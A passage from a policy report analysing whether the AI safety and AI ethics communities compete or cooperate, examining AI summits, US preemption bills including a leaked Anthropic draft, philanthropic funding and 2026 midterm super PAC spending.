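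An alliance can also be broad even if its members agree on little. Suppose a safety researcher and an accelerationist both sign a statement accusing an AI company of hypocrisy. The researcher wants the company to slow down, while the accelerationist wants it to stop warning people about its own products. Both may be sincere, but they agree only on the accusation. A campaign against one unpopular target can attract a wider range of people than any plan for what to do next.

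The institute's February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters is separate evidence of popular support. Asked to choose between two approaches, 80 percent preferred one that kept humans in charge, protected children and held companies accountable, while 10 percent preferred fast development with few rules. Majorities of both Trump and Harris voters chose the first. But the institute wrote both options and combined several popular ideas in the first. The poll therefore shows broad sympathy for the declaration's aims but provides much less evidence of which aims voters would give up to get the others.

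### What the signers did afterwards

If the declarations were more than an exchange of names, some signers should have changed their programmes, spending or lobbying. The best evidence of such a change concerns the main organiser, the Future of Life Institute, which was founded to prevent extreme, large-scale risks. In February 2026, it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign of up to 8 million dollars in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions, so the institute was now putting staff time into a present harm.

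The timing doesn't prove that the alliance caused this. The campaign began after the New Orleans meeting but before the declaration appeared, and the institute may have planned both projects much earlier. The timing also doesn't show whether the institute wanted to win popular support for a ban on superintelligence or had listened to parents, though the counsellors get the same training either way.

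Project Liberty committed people as well as its name. Tomicah Tillemann signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute and became chief executive of the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Sanders went further than most signers of either text. Earlier in September, he and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and by then Bender, Hanna and Maréchal had already publicly scorned him for his position. But his change of emphasis was visible before the assembly, so the assembly cannot have caused it.

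Weingarten's union is harder to judge because its agreement with Microsoft continued work on AI in schools that it was already doing. A signer whose programme already matched the declaration had nothing to change. For most of the other endorsers, news reports and the organisers' own announcements mention no new spending, staff or lobbying that followed from signing. Tax returns may provide better evidence, but most American charities will not file those covering 2026 until 2027. The strongest evidence would be spending outside an organisation's usual work, such as a safety group paying lobbyists to work on discrimination in lending, or a civil liberties group hiring someone to work on loss of control.

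## Summits, institutes and bills: whose priorities survived

A declaration can include all its signers' demands, but governments have to choose which ones to act on. If ethics researchers are right about the priority charge, we would expect governments to have acted on catastrophic risk and neglected present harms. If safety researchers are right, we would expect the reverse. Both communities can point to examples since 2023. The most informative cases are American bills that could have given one community what it wanted at the other's expense.

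### AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that needed attention, but the work they planned was mainly about frontier AI.

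The guests were mostly officials, company executives and researchers, but they included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mainly on present harms. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complaining that the summit marginalised the people AI was already affecting and focused on remote dangers. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in London that week when she asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an older man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

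By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had reversed. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered access, jobs, energy use and market concentration, but contained very little about catastrophic risk. This time the complaints came from people in AI safety, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called the summit a missed opportunity. Britain and the United States refused to sign, Britain partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

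The Paris text was not binding, so it did less to address present harms than its themes suggest. President Emmanuel Macron's promise of 109 billion euros in AI investment in France attracted more attention than any other announcement.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South, and admitted far more people than the hundred or so who attended Bletchley. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, science and economic growth. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the final declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. Critics thought the declaration was too general to protect the public.

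Ethics researchers therefore had more reason to complain in 2023, and safety researchers did in 2025. But neither community seems to have gained much from the other's loss. The agendas followed the hosts' priorities: Sunak wanted leadership on frontier safety, Macron wanted investment, and India wanted wider access to the technology.

### Britain's institute drops bias

AI ethics suffered a clearer loss three days after the Paris summit, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had set it up in 2023 to test advanced models, and the original plans covered effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control. The government now said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The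 Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

This is good evidence that a government can drop a central concern of AI ethics while keeping the concerns of AI safety. In July 2025, the institute announced a £15 million alignment research programme, so work on loss of control continued under the new name. Britain's equality and data protection regulators could still act on biased software, but they lacked the institute's access to unreleased models.

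The decision is weaker evidence about the alliance, since nothing in the announcement suggests that safety researchers had asked for it. The government dropped the present harm that ethics researchers have studied most, but it kept those that police deal with, such as fraud and child abuse. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

### The data-centre moratorium

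In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building data centres. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the ban would last until Congress passed legislation to make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. The bill would also impose broad export controls, because developers might otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.

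People could support the same ban for very different reasons, several of which appear in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. For each group, the last column of this table gives an outcome that might satisfy that group but give the others nothing they wanted.

| Supporters | Main reason | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Residents near a site | Water, electricity bills, rural landscape | The developer builds elsewhere |
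| Unions | Lost jobs, surveillance at work | Contracts that limit employers' use of AI |
| Child-safety campaigners | Chatbots that harm teenagers | Rules for chatbots |
| AI safety advocates | Loss of control over future systems | Limits on training advanced models |

Residents have been the most successful of these groups. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar data centre, and more than a hundred spoke. The township then halted data-centre development for six months, and the developer withdrew. The news site Heatmap, cited by Understanding AI, counted more than 25 projects cancelled across the country in 2025 after local opposition, about 40 percent of the projects that faced such opposition. By spring 2026, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans.

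However, a local victory can just move a project elsewhere. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. Residents who have protected their own town may also lose interest in AI.

Water was the reason press reports most often gave for local opposition to data centres, and almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned it. But Understanding AI says that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, and some safety advocates agree. To join these campaigns, those advocates would have to work with people whose claim about water they think is wrong. Nathalie Maréchal had the same problem in reverse when colleagues suggested that she work with people who believed AI could cause human extinction.

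The bill also doesn't define "safe" and "effective", the words that determine when the ban ends. If Congress taxed AI companies, capped electricity prices and required chatbots to carry warnings, a majority could declare AI safe and lift the ban without limiting the development of more capable systems. Safety advocates would then have gained nothing from the leverage that the moratorium gave every group.

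### Whether populism carries catastrophic risk or drops it

The journalist Shakeel Hashim feared this outcome, and in Transformer he called AI safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Environmental and labour groups have more members and larger lobbies, so they are likely to win when the coalition has to choose. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez instead applied the word "existential" to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, much as Harris had in 2023. Hashim expected Ocasio-Cortez to succeed Sanders as the leader of left-wing populism and wondered whether catastrophic risk would then disappear from its programme.

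Hashim thought that expert-designed rules with real force were also unlikely to pass, and that populism might be the only way to get catastrophic risk considered at all. He did not conclude that safety advocates should stay away from it, but he doubted whether anyone could build a lasting coalition that cared about both kinds of harm.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is more hopeful. It argues that the worries of people outside the movement ("normies") about jobs, surveillance and children could bring catastrophic risk into politics. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the campaign group Humans First, says that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that organised constituencies will shape the result. He sees both the concerns that draw crowds and loss of control as results of unaccountable corporate power. John Sherman, who runs a small non-profit that warns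 the public about extinction, describes the other concerns as side roads to the same destination.

The policy commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement that combines AI safety with other causes. He thinks AI safety's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also fears that a movement with so many causes would neglect extinction risk. The reply in Transformer is that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, as message tests have also found, so campaigners may need to link it to other causes to get public attention.

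Each side of the coalition has found the other hard to work with. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, went to a protest in Britain organised jointly by PauseAI and a left-leaning group. He thought the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies and that the other group wasn't really cooperating. On the labour side, the writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk had alienated some people. However, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024. Its members lost nothing by doing so, but the union was backing a specific bill before the legislature, which went further than expressing general concern.

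So far, Sanders's record favours the hopeful case. By September 2026, he was proposing a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, so catastrophic risk had become more prominent in his programme since March. But he is one senator, and Hashim asked what would happen after him.

### Preemption and the unity of 2025

Preemption, where a national law overrides state law, is a harder test of the agreement than a moratorium that had almost no chance of passing. Most American rules on AI come from the states. Colorado and other states have passed laws on biased decisions, deepfakes and chatbots, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Congress could give safety advocates a strong national law in exchange for overriding the states' rules on present harms.

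The first major attempt to block state AI laws offered nobody anything in return. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee instead proposed making some federal funding conditional on a similar freeze. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the freeze could eliminate public-interest laws on many subjects without a federal replacement. The group also campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it was defending laws beyond those that address its own side's concerns.

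Most of the other groups also opposed the freeze, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the AFL-CIO, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the AI safety group Encode. Amodei opposed it too. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he urged Congress in a *New York Times* essay to write transparency rules for AI companies instead.

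The freeze's supporters then tried to split the opposition with an offer close to the separate deal in the vote-trading example. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who later spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. It exempted laws on children's safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, but only if they did not place an undue burden on AI. Blackburn withdrew within about a day, after child-safety campaigners and others objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

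A second attempt that year, through the annual defence bill, also failed, and President Trump turned to an executive order instead. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, an early version attacked California's law for resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It also blamed advocates of "fear-based regulatory capture" for laws like California's and Colorado's. Colorado's law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, so the draft attacked a leading state law from each community's agenda.

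Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Policy analysts also warned that federal preemption could cap protections for workers and consumers.

The two communities' unity against preemption was real, but it required no sacrifice, because both stood to lose state laws they valued and neither would have gained anything. The 2025 fights show that the alliance could defend those laws against a common threat, but not what either community would do if Congress offered it enough in return for accepting preemption.

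### The offer of June 2026

Congress came closer to offering something in return in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 freeze, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who calls himself "an AI safety guy", considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed.

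The draft would have required frontier companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Licensed auditors would have checked whether the companies' precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Bullock thought the rule-writing power was especially valuable. Illinois also requires audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors. He expected those auditors to compete by causing the least trouble unless a regulator set minimum standards.

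In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, this would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Bullock doubted that courts would separate development from use so clearly. He cited a Supreme Court ruling that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pig meat, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate in that way. Federal law might likewise override a state law on chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

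On Bullock's reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden several laws on present harms:

- a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material;
- a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data;
- the Colorado law that had replaced the state's earlier, stricter one on algorithmic bias;
- some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

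Trahan's office confirmed the effect on the training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The new audits would not have replaced any of these protections, because the auditors would have looked for catastrophic risks.

By Bullock's account, most of the AI safety community rejected this trade, contrary to what the priority charge predicts, and child-safety advocates also opposed the draft. He thought both groups would probably drop their opposition if the bill overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with stronger federal ones. He judged the existing draft worse than no law at all. The Washington Examiner reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it too, and a House Democratic commission on AI came out against it within hours.

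Bullock, though, was motivated less by solidarity than by fear of losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when he expected AI to be more dangerous and strict rules to be easier to enact. He also thought it made no political sense to antagonise the supporters of popular child-safety laws. Because the same clause threatened both communities, the refusal can't show what safety advocates would have done if only their allies had stood to lose.

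Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would still override state laws on frontier AI. But it explicitly exempts child safety and some other subjects, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The sponsors may have added the exemptions because of the objections in June. If so, joint opposition protected some state laws on present harms.

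### The leaked Anthropic bill

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks" (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). An ethics researcher had reason to be wary of that condition, because a law that did nothing about bias could meet it, and it left open which state laws Congress could then override.

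On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a visibly unfinished 37-page text, last edited on 29 September. Under the bill, outside evaluators would have assessed the largest developers every 180 days, and the Commerce Department could have asked a federal court in Washington to suspend a dangerous model, initially for 45 days.

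The grounds for suspension were narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's report, the model had to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so discrimination would not have counted, however many people it affected.

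The preemption clause covered state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation but left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Rijo adds that states would have kept their laws on privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. The laws at risk were mostly those that AI safety advocates had fought for, which is not what the priority charge would predict.

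The backlash therefore came from people in AI safety. Besides preemption, Hashim objected mainly that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or federal standards, and that the government would find it very hard to block a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a judge would have to consider the harm that suspending a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

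Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within three days of the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the text favoured state powers where it was ambiguous. He conceded that the preemption wording needed work and promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had said it would accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft bill didn't provide one.

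Amodei went further in early December, in a post translated in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He accepted that the preemption wording was too broad and said he hadn't read the draft, because the company had never meant it as a serious push to pass a complete bill. He now wanted federal law to act mainly as a floor that states could exceed, rather than a ceiling. If Congress required companies to report a dangerous incident within three days, for example, California could still require a report within one.

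Amodei also defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it follow a careful procedure, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge may be stricter in practice. Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, since some disasters can't be undone. They disagree about how institutions behave under pressure, and neither position is obviously the AI ethics one.

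The promised rewrite is now in doubt. Amodei wrote that he wasn't sure Anthropic would draft legislative text again, and that an informal framework for members of Congress to use might work better.

### What the bills do to the priority charge

The four proposals differed in what they offered and in whose laws they would have overridden:

| Proposal | Federal rules on catastrophic risk | State laws on frontier safety | State laws on present harms |
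|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze, 2025 | None | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed audits | Blocked for three years | Some blocked, others uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed evaluators, power to stop risky models | Blocked | Child safety and some others exempt |
| Leaked Anthropic draft, 2026 | Self-certified evaluators, suspension by a court | Largely blocked | Mostly kept |

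None of them would have let safety advocates keep their own laws by giving up their allies' laws. The June draft came closest, and most safety advocates opposed it. This is evidence against the strong form of the priority charge, that safety advocates will abandon work on present harms as soon as somebody offers a good law on catastrophic risk. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, because safety advocates have never had to defend a state discrimination law when their own laws were safe.

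The table doesn't show that governments have treated some present harms differently from others. American politicians have repeatedly exempted child safety from preemption. Cruz did so in 2025, Trump told officials in an executive order not to seek to override state child-safety laws, and the White House put children first in its proposed framework for legislation. Discrimination laws have had much less protection. Trump's officials attacked Colorado's law on algorithmic bias, and Colorado itself replaced it with one that was easier on business. Britain made a similar choice when its institute kept working on child abuse and dropped bias. Child protection has strong support in both American parties, unlike discrimination law. Ethics researchers are right that some of their concerns keep losing, but governments seldom dropped those concerns to make room for catastrophic risk.

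These bills also give only limited support to safety researchers' fear of dilution. Child-safety and labour groups helped defeat the 2025 freeze, which would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk as well as the laws those groups wanted. Populists put forward a vague moratorium, but the bills that Congress considered more seriously had detailed provisions on frontier models.

The choice may become harder in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), one academic says Trump would veto any regulation they passed, while another expects them to concentrate on national security risks but sees some hope for a data privacy law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes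 five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress. All five concern frontier models. If such a law sets only minimum standards, people harmed by present systems will keep the protections they already have. But it could still use up the votes and committee time that a national law on privacy or discrimination would need.

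## Grants and campaign money: whether the allies compete

AI safety and AI ethics both need money, as well as votes and committee time. The charge that they compete for money holds only if one community's gain reduces what the other receives, and by enough that the loser would do better outside the alliance. An ethics group loses nothing when a safety group wins a grant that the donor would never have offered to an ethics group.

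### Three possible cases

Suppose that safety groups receive $60 million a year and ethics groups $40 million, and that safety groups then find another $30 million. The effect on ethics groups depends on where the new money comes from:

| Case | Safety groups | Ethics groups | Ethics share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the change | $60m | $40m | 40% |
| One fixed pot | $90m | $10m | 10% |
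| Separate donors | $90m | $40m | 31% |
| A growing pot | $90m | $50m | 36% |

A fall in the ethics community's share of funding doesn't prove that it competes with the safety community for money. The share falls when funders who support both communities move money from ethics to safety. But it also falls when safety attracts donors who would not have given to ethics anyway, and it can fall even when publicity about AI persuades some new donors to support ethics. If the share fell from 40 to 30 percent, ethics groups would still receive more money as long as total funding grew by more than a third.

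Groups with separate donors can still compete indirectly. A rich group can outbid a poor one for lawyers and researchers, and it can afford to visit more legislators. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, writes that the two camps "compete for regulatory oxygen". Ethics groups could lose that competition even if they kept all their grants.

### Foundation money

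The main funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Estimates of what Moskovitz and similar donors have spent on AI safety differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* puts the total at hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, spent on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate of more than $1 billion by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of "AI doom" organisations. Her total includes money from Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange.

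The largest estimate comes from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. According to a *New York Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group found that a network of donors around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. These figures probably include much giving unrelated to AI, since Coefficient and the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna have committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes alone (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

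On the other side, the largest recent pledge is Humanity AI. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years to give people more say over AI. Their plans cover democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part of the money will go to AI ethics as this report uses the term.

The foundations' pledge would come to $100 million a year if spread evenly, about the same as Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion spread over ten years. This doesn't show that the two communities are equally well funded, because the first figure is a promise and the second is a critic's estimate of past spending. Safety donors probably give far more now than they did ten years ago, and the foundations also make grants outside Humanity AI. These figures also don't show whether ethics grants fell as safety grants rose. Checking that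 would require yearly totals for both communities under one definition.

The donors' names are more informative than the totals. None of the four people in Weiss-Blatt's estimate is behind Humanity AI. Ford and MacArthur were supporting AI ethics before the 2023 letters, and helped Timnit Gebru start DAIR in 2021. For philanthropy, this fits the view that the two communities have separate donors better than the view that they compete for a fixed pool of money.

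At least one funder is involved in both efforts. Omidyar Network helps lead Humanity AI, and the Omidyar group helps steer the Pro-Human AI Coalition. If Omidyar paid for the coalition's work by cutting its grants on discrimination, the two causes would be competing for a fixed budget, but both could gain if it used new money.

### Money from the AI boom

The best evidence that the pool of funding is growing is a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Berger compared this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast covers giving to all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so, as Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

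If AI ethics received 1 percent of that money, it would get $400 million a year, four times the yearly average that Humanity AI has promised. But many of the new donors will be people who made their fortunes at AI companies, and those who give to AI causes may prefer the safety groups they already know. The total could grow quickly without much of it reaching people who study biased hiring or data workers' pay.

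Much of the new philanthropic money may not go to AI causes. Coefficient expects large increases in philanthropic funding and is spending faster as a result, but the $3.5 billion it announced in November 2026 is for global health, including $2 billion for malaria. It has also promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). A safety group applying to Coefficient may therefore face more serious competition from malaria charities than from groups that audit AI systems for bias.

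The boom could also end. Chen, writing for other AI safety funders, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and the company employees who donate certainly do. After a crash, safety groups might turn to the foundations that now support AI ethics. Those foundations would have lost money too, and the two communities, which today mostly have separate donors, could end up sharing a fixed or shrinking pool of money.

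### Spending in the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending is easier to trace than grants because super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, must report what they spend. The totals still vary by tracker and date. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign finance, had counted $43.3 million from AI-focused super PACs by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The post-election edition of *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million as of 6 November, three days after the election, using a tracker run by Transformer. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is consistent with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which reports that crypto and AI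 super PACs together spent $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI.

Donors gave much more than the committees spent. Campaign Legal Center reported in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center groups Anthropic with OpenAI as "Big AI", while Gage counts Anthropic's money on the side of AI safety. The $180 million therefore includes money that paid for the campaign in favour of regulation, as well as money given to oppose it.

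Gage counted $27.9 million in spending by the side that wanted lighter regulation and $44.4 million by the side that wanted more. Most of the $27.9 million came from Leading the Future, a network whose main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network wanted a single national law that overrode state rules. The other side had two kinds of organisation, which trackers label "pro-safety" although their aims differ.

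Public First, the larger group, campaigns for binding rules on frontier companies and supports candidates in both parties through two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network, and some Anthropic researchers donated to its super PACs. Anthropic's condition limits what its money can buy directly, but a group that no longer has to raise funds for its policy work can ask other donors to pay for advertisements.

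Gage calls the other kind "AI populists", because they object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. Guardrails Alliance has support from AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Its super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million in spending that month.

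AI ethics, in Gage's words, "has influence but no political spending". Tax law is part of the reason. It bars American charities and the private foundations that fund them from supporting or opposing candidates, so Humanity AI could not have paid for campaign advertisements. Safety donors faced the same rule for their charities but got around it by giving as individuals or through other kinds of organisation.

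Ethics groups had no campaign money, so safety advocates took none from them. The closest thing to a shared budget is that of the American Federation of Teachers, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and helps fund Guardrails. Money the union spends on attack advertisements can't go to its work with schools, but the union chose to spend it, which suggests that it expected to gain from the alliance.

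Present harms also featured in the campaign. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two campaign advertisements mentioning big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were corruption, data centres and the cost of living, but some candidates talked about protecting children or about AI that denies people health cover. Tech Oversight campaigns against the largest technology companies and wants Democrats to think the message works, so it has a reason to include as many races as it can, but the increase is too large to come from generous counting alone. Candidates were paying to talk about several present harms without any help from AI ethics groups, though bias was not among the themes Tech Oversight identified.

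### Whether the "pro-safety" networks backed opposite candidates

Members of the alliance spent on the same side in the biggest race of the year, which suggests that elections are not dividing them. In June, safety groups spent $21.3 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Public First's Democratic arm provided $15 million, and Guardrails added $395,000. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and a super PAC with about $10 million from Michael Bloomberg supported him.

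The general election was more complicated. The table shows some of the races Gage names. A dash means Gage mentions no spending by that group.

| Race | Public First | Guardrails or Tomorrow Together | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 11 | For Scott Wiener (D) | – | – |
| California 34 | – | Against Jimmy Gomez (D) | – |
| Florida 25 | For Scott Singer (R) | – | For Jared Moskowitz (D) |
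| Montana 1 | – | Against Aaron Flint (R) | For Aaron Flint (R) |
| Nebraska Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R) | – | – |
| North Carolina 1 | – | Against Laurie Buckhout (R) | For Laurie Buckhout (R) |
| Ohio Senate | – | Against Jon Husted (R) | – |

In the general election races that Gage lists, Public First never supported a candidate whom either populist group opposed. But Public First and the populist groups mostly avoided each other's races, so this is weaker evidence of harmony than the joint support for Bores.

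The allies nearly clashed in the Nebraska race. Public First supported Ricketts, the sitting Republican senator, while one of the advertisements that Tech Oversight collected attacked him for tax giveaways to Meta. Crypto super PACs also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn, so a progressive who cared about corporate power would have seen Public First on the same side as the crypto industry. In Florida, Public First supported a Republican against a Democrat whom Leading the Future preferred. A safety advocate can defend both choices because a law needs votes from both parties, but an ally whose other goals depend on a Democratic majority might not accept that defence.

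The tension was more direct in primaries. In North Carolina's 4th District in March, Public First's Democratic arm supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive endorsed by Bernie Sanders. Progressives could see a network close to an AI company helping to defeat one of their own. Less than two months later, Sanders hosted Max Tegmark and others to discuss the extinction threat from AI. Tegmark's institute and Public First are separate organisations, so Sanders could work with one part of the safety community even though another had spent against his candidate.

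California's primary system sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other in November. In San Francisco's congressional race, Public First supported Scott Wiener, who wrote the catastrophic risk bill SB 1047, against Connie Chan, a city supervisor from the party's progressive wing. It gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and Wiener won. A voter who agreed with safety advocates about frontier models but preferred Chan on housing or labour had to decide which issue mattered more.

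In Los Angeles, the populists upset their allies. Guardrails opposed Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat, and the campaign committee of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended him as someone who had fought for AI safeguards. Curi reports that some Democrats feared Guardrails' willingness to attack members of their party would help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

None of these contests was simply between AI ethics and AI safety, but they show that campaign money can divide an alliance even when its members aren't competing for donations. This can happen because only one candidate can win a seat in Congress and voters choose for many reasons, whereas joint statements on AI don't require anyone to choose between candidates.

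The results will probably encourage both kinds of group to continue. All ten candidates whom the populists opposed in the general election lost. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost. Gage warns against crediting the money for these results, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the populists' targets were Republicans. But if Public First concludes that Republicans are a poor investment, it will have fewer reasons to spend against its progressive allies' party in 2028.

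### Whether money buys the agreement

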